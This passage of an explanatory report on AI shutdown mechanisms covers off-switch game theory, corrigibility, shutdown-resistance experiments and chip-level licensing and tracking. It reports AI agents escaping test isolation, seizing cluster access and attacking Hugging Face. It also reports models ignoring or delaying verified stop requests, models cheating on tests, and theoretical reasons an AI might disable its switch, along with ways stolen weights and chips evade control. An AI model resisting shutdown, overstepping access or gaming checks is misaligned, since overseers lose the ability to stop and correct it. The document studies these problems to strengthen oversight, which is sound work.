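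0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose all three safeguards share a blind spot and miss the same 100 failures. Their combined miss rate is then 10%, so the second and third add nothing.

Real safeguards would probably fall somewhere in between, and even a small overlap in what they miss makes them much less effective together. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 failures have a cause that defeats all three safeguards, which otherwise fail independently, and each safeguard still misses 100 in total. Together they now miss about 11 failures instead of one. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would miss the same 10. Finding and removing the shared cause would be more useful.

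Anthropic's testing incidents are a real example of a shared cause. According to TechRadar, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, so the mistake that connected the tests to the internet also made their instructions false. Isolation and any caution the models had learned in training would have counted on paper as two safeguards. The isolation failed, and the caution probably failed with it, because the models had reason to think that the targets weren't real.

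Safeguards could also fail together because two monitoring tools run on the same AI model, or because the gateway and the emergency shutdown depend on the same administrator's password. The arithmetic also treats failures as accidents, but an agent that is trying to reach a goal may keep probing until it finds the gap in each safeguard. The July agents shared what they learned on a message board, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Against agents like these, three safeguards would probably miss more than 0.1% even if their designers had shared nothing.

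### The reply from supporters of a central switch

Supporters of a central switch can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that the layers would be independent. A developer that withdraws its best model loses customers to competitors, a cloud company that cuts off a developer may lose one of its largest accounts, and an auditor who fails a client may lose the contract. Even if their technical systems were entirely separate, fear of losing money could make all three hesitate in the same week, and extra layers add almost no protection when they share a cause of failure like this.

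This is a serious objection, and good engineering does not resolve it. Some changes to the incentives would help. For example, a regulator could assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from an industry levy, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a client. A public authority also doesn't lose customers when a model goes offline. But a government that uses the model itself, or wants its own country's developers to stay ahead, is still under pressure to keep the model running.

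Supporters also point out that somebody has to decide when the holders disagree. A cloud company might want to cut off a developer whose agents are attacking one hospital, while the developer objects that twenty other hospitals rely on the same model. IT Brew raises a smaller version of the question, whether a software supplier or the customer's technology chief gets to press the button. Klaassen and Frazier consider it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch under current proposals, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warns that shutdown power can become a weapon if it is too concentrated and can be useless when it is needed if it is too diffuse.

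How well distributed safeguards work depends heavily on whether their holders must agree before anyone acts. The 2024 chip proposal came with a suggestion, reported by Slashdot, that several parties should have to approve a potentially risky training task. Requiring agreement makes sense before starting a task, since a delay usually wastes only time and money. If the same rule applied to stopping, any holder could block an emergency shutdown. In an emergency, a layered system therefore needs to let any holder stop the part it controls, and to require wider agreement for a restart.

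If any one of several safeguards can stop a job, more harmless jobs will be stopped by mistake. Three safeguards that each wrongly stopped 1% of harmless jobs, independently of one another, would together stop nearly 3%. Businesses would soon press for looser settings or find ways round the safeguards. Somebody therefore needs the legal authority to settle disputes quickly and to order restarts as well as shutdowns. A court or public agency could have that authority without holding passwords or being able to operate the machines.

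## Would a capable system let itself be switched off?

Most of the stopping points described earlier don't depend on the model's cooperation. When an engineer halts a server, the model on it stops, whatever its goal. Cooperation matters when an agent receives the order to stop as a message in the middle of a task and has to end its own work, including programs it has started elsewhere. It also matters when an agent has enough access to interfere with the switch before anyone uses it. The agents that gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters in July may have been in that position.

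### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to one human, one machine and one decision. The machine is considering an action, and it moves first. It has three choices:

1. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch.
2. It can switch itself off.
3. It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

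The machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. The human knows what she wants but can't write it down completely.

Suppose the machine thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 4 on average:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits, and the human is a perfect judge, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad:

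0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone and waiting for the human's decision, which gives it information it lacks. This holds even if the machine has no built-in tendency to obey. A lightning strike would also switch the machine off, but lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so the machine would gain nothing by staying exposed to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever, by the machine's estimate, the action could turn out either good or bad.

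People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth less:

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If the human errs more often than that, a machine sincerely trying to help her has a reason to bypass her.

A machine that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, even for a good judge. If it is sure the action is worth +10, acting at once gives 10 and waiting gives 10 × (1 − *e*), which is never more than 10. Near-certainty has almost the same effect, as the table shows for the same two payoffs.

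| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes the machine should bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. In their model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, so those mistakes do less harm than the toddler's would. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), solved the game for any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error.

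The game assumes that the machine is trying to serve the human and that its uncertainty is about the right thing. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already pointed out how the second assumption could fail. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can complain if it does something alarming. The machine might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn, but it would still resist attempts to stop the drugging by switching it off. Today's language models don't calculate expected values before each action, as the machine in the game does. The game describes an incentive that designers might try to create, but it is a poor guide to how existing products will behave.

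### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a machine helps a woman delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has code that suits only one version, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs:

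| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, the woman should refuse if she has version 1.0, since running the code would give her an average payoff of −1, and approve if she has version 2.0. Over the four equally likely cases, this plan has an average payoff of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. A better plan is for the machine to run the older code without asking, and to ask only when it has the newer code, which can crash her computer. That plan has an average payoff of (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Although the woman is perfectly rational and the machine has exactly the same goals as she does, under the best plan it runs the code without asking her half the time.

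Garber and colleagues proved that such a machine can always defer to a human who has all the information it has, and never needs to defer to one who has no information beyond its own. Between these extremes, the best plan sometimes has the machine defer less when the human is given more information or the two can exchange a short message. But if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision.

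In this model, the machine avoids shutdown only when doing so helps the human. But an operator who sees an agent bypass its overseer can't easily tell whether the agent is being helpful or dangerous.

### What follows for a distant control centre

None of these papers discusses a control centre, so what follows is an inference. Machines built on the principle of the off-switch game would have less reason to defer to a distant centre than to an engineer who knew the task. Suppose the engineer makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. In the first example, waiting for her is worth 8 − 1.2 = 6.8, while acting at once is worth 4. If the staff of a centre that watches thousands of systems are wrong 40% of the time, waiting for them is worth only 8 − 4.8 = 3.2, so the machine would have a reason to disable the centre's switch.

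The centre could also be the better judge. It might know, for example, that copies of the same model had started breaking into servers elsewhere, which neither the engineer nor the machine could see. Its order would then deserve more weight than the engineer's, and including the reason would help the machine recognise this. But in an emergency, people need a kill switch that works whether or not the machine trusts their judgement or finds the reason convincing.

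### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues, most of whom worked at MIRI, called a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such a system tolerates or assists people who want to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it stays correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems. They tried to write down a goal that would produce this behaviour in the simplest case, a machine with a shutdown button. It had to meet five conditions:

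1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Giving a machine a normal goal to pursue until someone presses the off button, and a reward for stopping afterwards, can give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If the reward is worth less to the machine than carrying on, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the reward is worth more, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Penalties for deception don't solve this, because the machine still has a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalties don't cover.

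Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested a way out. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless its designers had somehow made it indifferent to the outcome. Soares and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which the machine receives a correction if someone presses the button:

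value if pressed = reward for stopping + (expected value of carrying on − expected reward for stopping)

The correction makes the two outcomes equally valuable on average, so the machine won't give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. It meets the first condition and arguably the fifth, but has two serious faults.

The first is that the machine has no incentive to make sure the systems it builds can be stopped. Suppose it is writing software for the cranes on a building site, and making them obey a stop signal would take a little extra effort. The correction makes up for anything the machine loses by leaving the signal out, so it won't make the effort, however dangerous the cranes might be. This matters for current agents, which can start other programs and agents. *Human Control* (2023), a later formal treatment, counts a system as shut down only if all its subagents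 have stopped too.

The second fault is that the machine can gain by arranging to be shut down when things go badly. Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so carrying on is worth 10, and the correction raises the value of shutdown to 10 as well. The machine therefore builds the arm. A machine that couldn't reach its own button might instead do something destructive whenever events went badly, to make people press it. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still wide open.

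### What a machine learns from interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied the narrower problem that interrupting a machine while it is learning can teach it to avoid interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable machine might learn to disable its off switch.

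Orseau and Armstrong call a machine safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though nobody would interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, meets this definition. Q-learning estimates how good an action is as if the best available action will follow it. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, even if an interruption forced it, so Sarsa learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. They also proved a weaker result for an idealised learner that can master any predictable environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run that learner.

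The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume that the machine tries every action in every situation infinitely often. They also require that the button sometimes fails at first, because the machine might otherwise never explore enough to learn its task. The chance that the button works has to rise towards certainty as the machine learns.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. They mentioned policy search, which adjusts a machine's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Most reinforcement learning for language models is a form of policy search. Orseau and Armstrong's results also concern what a machine learns from past interruptions, but a language model that nobody has ever interrupted can still read in an e-mail that somebody plans to shut it down and work out what that would mean for its task.

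### The shutdown theorems

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises the main theorem from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 work on the shutdown button. The theorem concerns a machine that can leave the button alone or make it more or less likely that someone presses it. Thornley assumes that the machine has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Such a machine will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause it to be pressed if it prefers the future it expects after shutdown. Since most goals are easier to achieve by staying on, many machines would resist shutdown.

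Thorstad objects that a request to stop can change what the machine prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but drops it when asked. A machine might similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asked it to stop. The request would be evidence that something was wrong, as in the off-switch game, and a machine that respected people's wishes would also care whether it was defying them. Thornley's theorem therefore supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that the machine would stay unconcerned about human wishes even after an emphatic warning.

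This is a fair criticism of what the theorem proves, but it doesn't help with systems whose training has failed to give them that kind of respect, and an emergency switch is mainly for those systems.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, covers situations that a machine never met in training. They assume the machine is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the right behaviour during training. In some new situations, far more of those goals favour staying on than stopping, so the machine would probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks the assumption is unrealistic because models generalise from experience. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and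 colleagues, arguing that a result about most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

### How current models respond

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models in earlier tests interfered with a shutdown mechanism. Researchers disagree about why. The models might have been protecting themselves, as Omohundro's reasoning predicts. Or they might have been trying to finish the task, or unsure which of their instructions took priority. The reason matters because clearer instructions could resolve confusion about priorities but would do little to stop a model from protecting itself.

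Thorstad describes experiments in which researchers changed the instructions. When they told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. When they added that this took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to comply. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model protecting itself should have resisted more after hearing this, so the result counts against self-preservation as the explanation, at least in that test.

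Biyani and colleagues ran a much broader test. They inserted a shutdown request at various points in recordings of agents working on programming tasks and of real developers working with a coding assistant. They then asked seven recent models to continue from there. The six versions of the request ranged from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

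The researchers also ran a smaller version without signatures, and another in which they planted a false stop request in a file or database result that the agent would read. There, the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for the set of tasks on which the models complied least.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped by a planted request |
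|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini usually obeyed requests from both its operator and strangers. Fable ignored nearly all the planted requests, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones when they were unsigned. It complied with every genuine request that was signed, which suggests that it had ignored the others because it could not verify the sender. If a control centre ever sends shutdown orders directly to agents, the agents will need a reliable way to check their source.

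In the developers' sessions, 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. Kimi confirmed one request but still put off stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In another case, it treated the budget warning as a reason to work faster. Both responses look more like a drive to finish the task, or a misreading of the request, than a wish to survive.

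The overall breakdown of reasons is less clear. In the developers' sessions, 26% of non-compliant responses put the task first, 21% called the request suspicious and 8% said the work was nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues don't list self-preservation as a separate category, though the 17% of responses classed as "other" could include it. On one set of programming tasks, about half the non-compliant responses gave no reason. A separate AI system classified the responses, and the researchers warn that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

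The wording made a large difference. Without signatures, the models ignored the budget warning in 21% and 31% of trials on the two sets of programming tasks. They ignored a message that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt in 0.9% and 3.1%. So there is no sign yet that today's models are especially inclined to defy an overseer, as machines built on the off-switch game might be.

### What a good score proves

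GPT-5.6 Sol failed to comply with shutdown requests in at most 0.3% of trials in any of the three main settings, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The low failure rate is consistent with the attack because nobody was asking the agents to stop for most of it. A model that complies with shutdown requests can still do serious damage before anyone sends one.

Small failure rates also matter more when there are many agents. If people had sent a stop request to all 1,200 agents on the July message board, and each agent had a 0.3% chance of ignoring it, about four would have continued. At Qwen's worst rate with signatures, about 140 would have continued. This assumes the agents decide independently, but agents that share a message board might persuade one another to stop or continue.

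The tests measure only what an agent does after it receives a request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues point out. Their tests also cover only goals that people gave the model in its instructions. A model with a harmful goal left over from training might resist more strongly. Supporters of a kill switch worry most about these cases.

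A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. To check for this, Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The estimates averaged at least 0.95 for the standard programming tasks and 0.79 for the developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The developers' sessions are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary behaviour, and in them four of the seven models complied every time.

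### Training a system to accept shutdown

Thornley's theorem implies that a machine that prefers one outcome will interfere with the button, so he suggests training it to have no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one. It would still prefer a productive hour to a wasted one, but it wouldn't prefer a day to an hour.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tried this in small simulated worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its own shutdown. Their training method rewards the agent less for a run length that it keeps choosing. They measured its neutrality from the probability *p* of each possible length:

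neutrality = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A second measure, usefulness, compares the number of coins the agent collects with the best possible result for a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad argues that an agent can score perfectly on this definition of usefulness and still lose a lot. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects 100. A neutral agent does so only half the time and collects 50.5 on average, yet its usefulness score is perfect because it collects everything available in each run. The loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance is strong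 enough to justify it. The tax would be highest for agents that do long tasks and can influence how long they run, which are also the agents whose resistance would be most worrying.

Other researchers have proposed different goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to each of the machine's possible acts. It requires the machine's preferences among acts and its preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other.

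In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest building a machine whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control and reached its own off switch, it would press the switch and do no further harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine might manipulate people into shutting it down, for example by threatening damage. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. But a machine has a reason to behave dangerously if it can't reach its own switch and has learned that people shut down dangerous machines.

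A more modest option, which Thorstad supports, is to include many shutdown requests in ordinary training so that stopping is familiar to the model. This needs no new theory of preferences.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of rewriting a goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates and shutdown. In one experiment, language models had to write code to pass a series of tests. They cheated about 90% of the time and were nearly always caught. With the rewritten goal, the models no longer tried to avoid being shut down for cheating. But the researchers put the goal in the models' instructions rather than training it into them, so anyone who controls a model's instructions could remove it.

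## Can one switch reach every copy of a model?

A shutdown order stops only the copies that its recipient can reach. The same order could take a model offline within hours or have almost no effect, depending on who holds the weights.

| Who has the weights | Who must act | What stops | What keeps running | What other users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The developer | Every public copy, and internal copies if the order covers them | Programs that agents have already started elsewhere | The model |
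| The developer and several cloud companies | All of them | The copies at each company that obeys | Copies at any company that the order misses | The model, and sometimes other services in the same cloud account |
| A thief as well | Whoever controls the thief's machines, once somebody finds them | The copies that investigators find | Copies on hidden machines or in uncooperative countries | The official service, if the authority closes it too |
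| Anyone who wants them | Everyone with a copy | Services whose operators obey | Private copies | The hosted versions, which law-abiding users are likeliest to depend on |

A central switch is strongest where the developer could have stopped the model anyway, and weakest where nobody controls all the copies.

### A model that only its developer runs

The June order against Anthropic was close to this case. Engineers usually begin by refusing new requests. They can revoke access keys, the long passwords that customers' programs send with each request, or set the serving software to reject every request for that model. The second method is usually faster because one change covers all customers. It also leaves them free to use the developer's other models. A revoked key may keep working for a few minutes because servers often reuse the result of a recent check.

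Requests already in progress need a separate step. For routine maintenance, engineers "drain" a server by sending it no new work and letting it finish what it has. In an emergency, they would cut that work off. They would also have to set the required number of running copies to zero, or the software that manages the servers would treat each stopped copy as a fault and start a replacement.

Somebody then has to look for copies outside the public service, such as those researchers are testing or versions with extra training that run under another name. Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of an internal model, so closing OpenAI's public service would have left them running.

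The developer's software already controls all these copies, however many data centres they run in, so a central switch adds little here beyond the power to decide whether to shut them down.

### A model that cloud companies also sell

Some developers let cloud companies offer their models. If a cloud company only forwards requests to the developer's servers, the developer can still stop the model. But if the cloud company runs copies on its own machines, it has its own customer accounts and access keys, which the developer may be unable to revoke. Every such company then has to stop the model in each region where it is offered. If one company never receives the order, or disputes it, customers can switch to that company within minutes. An agent can also switch if its program tries another supplier when one fails.

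A developer can encrypt a model's weights and release the decryption key only when a machine loads the model. Withholding the key prevents new copies from starting, but a copy already in a chip's memory keeps running until somebody stops it. A shutdown order addressed only to the developer therefore relies on the developer's contracts and encryption. Addressing the order to every company that serves the model avoids this.

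If a developer has lost control of its rented machines, or refuses to act, the cloud company can suspend its whole account. The company would be wise to cancel the account's administrative credentials and block its network traffic before stopping the machines, because an intruder with those credentials might otherwise start new ones or copy the weights elsewhere. Suspension also cuts off the developer's other models, its customer records and perhaps the monitoring its engineers need to understand the emergency.

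If the machines no longer respond to commands, staff at the data centre can open the circuit breakers between the backup batteries and the servers. Other customers on the same servers also lose service. When the power returns, the model may start again automatically unless somebody has disconnected its storage.

### Stolen weights

If an employee or an intruder copies the weights to a private server, the developer's access keys can't block use of that copy, because the thief runs it on separate serving software. If the authority closes the developer's service, honest customers lose access, but the thief can still use the model. The same problem would arise if a model managed to copy itself to a private server.

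The thief doesn't need much hardware. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and the memory of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80:

1,000 / 80 = 12.5

Thirteen chips could therefore hold the model, and two standard eight-chip servers would leave some memory free for running it. Together, the servers draw at most about 20 kilowatts, which would be hard to notice on a factory's electricity bill.

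Investigators must find a stolen copy before anyone can stop it, because until then nobody knows whom to order to shut it down. If the thief rents machines, the cloud company can suspend the account within minutes of identifying it. If the machines are in a private building, the police may need a warrant.

### Chips that need a licence to run

The licensed chips mentioned earlier are attractive because a thief can replace the serving software much more easily than the circuits in a chip. The current proposals grew out of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues from several universities, OpenAI and elsewhere. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* reports that Sastry and colleagues compared requiring several parties' approval to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

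*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that each unlock a fixed amount of computation on a chip. When that runs out, the operator needs another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or international bodies use such licences as a pause button for AI development. People could deliver the licences on a physical storage device, so the chips wouldn't have to be online.

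The size of the allowance determines how quickly the switch works. Suppose regulators allow enough for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, shared among 20,000 chips. Each chip may then perform 5 × 10²¹ operations, which would take 5 million seconds, or nearly two months, at a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. That might be a reasonable limit on training, but a thief with a fresh licence could run a stolen model for weeks after an emergency began, so an emergency switch needs allowances that last for hours or days.

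Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a more detailed design. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place, so Petrie's chip stops by default unless it keeps receiving permission. It contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each of which controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without. They work as follows:

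1. When the chip powers up, every block has an allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends these numbers to the authority.
3. The authority signs each number with a secret key, which turns it into a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with every operation, and the block stops working when it reaches zero.

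Each licence matches one random number, so an owner can't use it twice. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5% of an H100. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie considers several methods, including laser pulses that make a circuit skip a check and ion beams that rewire it. The most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the newest chips, and an attacker would have to make thousands of precise changes to each chip.

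Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. A thief who wants to run one stolen model needs only 13 chips and could afford to spend far more on each. The design would still make those 13 hard to unlock, but the thief could more easily buy older chips without security blocks.

Petrie also suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't shut down legitimate work. If the authority stopped issuing them at the start of an emergency, some chips would keep working until their last licence ran out. The agents found the credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July and the company locked them out on 13 July, so three-day licences might have expired too late to make any difference.

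Manufacturers could get a weaker version into use sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips might support licences within a year through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The chips would need certain security features, including protection against reinstalling the old firmware. Petrie, who proposed a firmware switch before designing the security blocks, warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it at a single point. But an attacker might struggle to repeat the attack on thousands of chips. Owners of chips outside the authority's reach might refuse to install the update.

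Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects built-in kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It says that its chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models, and that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted communications but gave officials a back door. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

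Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, because foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can turn off. Its objection is strongest against a secret control or one that covers every chip. A licence scheme could be public and apply only to chips in large AI data centres, so it would not affect medical scanners. Different batches of chips could also use different keys, as Petrie suggests, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all. But neither change removes the danger that a chip designed to stop when its licence expires could stop by mistake.

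### Chips that report where they are

As Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) explains, the Chip Security Act would let authorities locate a chip but not disable it, even if it had been smuggled. The bill is therefore not the kill switch for chips that the CyberScoop article mentioned earlier described. Its main purpose is to keep advanced American chips out of China.

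Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records a 42–0 committee vote for it in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but it had not when Eastland wrote.

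The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. A company might meet it with periodic inspections instead of a device in the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could move smuggled chips before the inspectors came.

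The hardest alternative to evade is to have the chip exchange signals with a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer unless someone can copy the chip's secret identity to another machine.

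The industry is divided on whether this is practical. An industry group that includes Nvidia called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on H100 chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give attackers a way into the systems that depend on the chips.

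Nvidia has since taken steps towards tracking its chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its location software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips.

A location report would help with stolen weights, because an authority would know which building to send an order or an inspector to. But the report would show only where the chip is, not which model it is running. The bill also covers only chips that leave the United States, so it wouldn't help find a stolen model running in Texas. Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to check its licence before connecting. He was already working on something similar in May 2025, when Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip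 smuggling* reported that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

### Public weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that a central switch depends on. The developer can delete the download page, and other websites can remove their copies, but anyone who already has the file keeps it. PC Gamer reports that executives from Microsoft and Meta avoided the question when a House of Lords committee asked them whether a company could recall an unsafe model.

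Cloud companies could refuse to run a particular open-weight model. They could identify it by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and people routinely retrain open models. To recognize altered copies, cloud companies would have to look inside customers' files and compare the weights with the original model's, or rely on customers to say what they were running. An order to block the model would still stop the popular hosted versions, and casual users might give up. Somebody determined to misuse the model would keep a private copy, and the order would not affect an agent already running on one.

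The largest open models need data-centre hardware, so a power like the one Alex Sobel proposed could reach many of their copies. Smaller open models run on a laptop, and no realistic power would reach all of their copies.

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the gap between the best open and closed models at about four months. This limits what a switch for hosted models can achieve. Suppose an authority takes a closed model offline on 1 January because it is dangerously good at hacking. If the average gap holds, an open model of similar ability will be available around 1 May, and nobody will be able to withdraw it. The shutdown will achieve little unless people use those four months to repair software that the model could have attacked.

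The gap is an average for general ability. An open model might take longer to match a particular dangerous skill, or its developer might notice the danger and decide not to publish the model. Once a model is published, no single company can control every copy, so an emergency order to the developer would come too late, and rules on open models have to work before release.

### Machines in other countries

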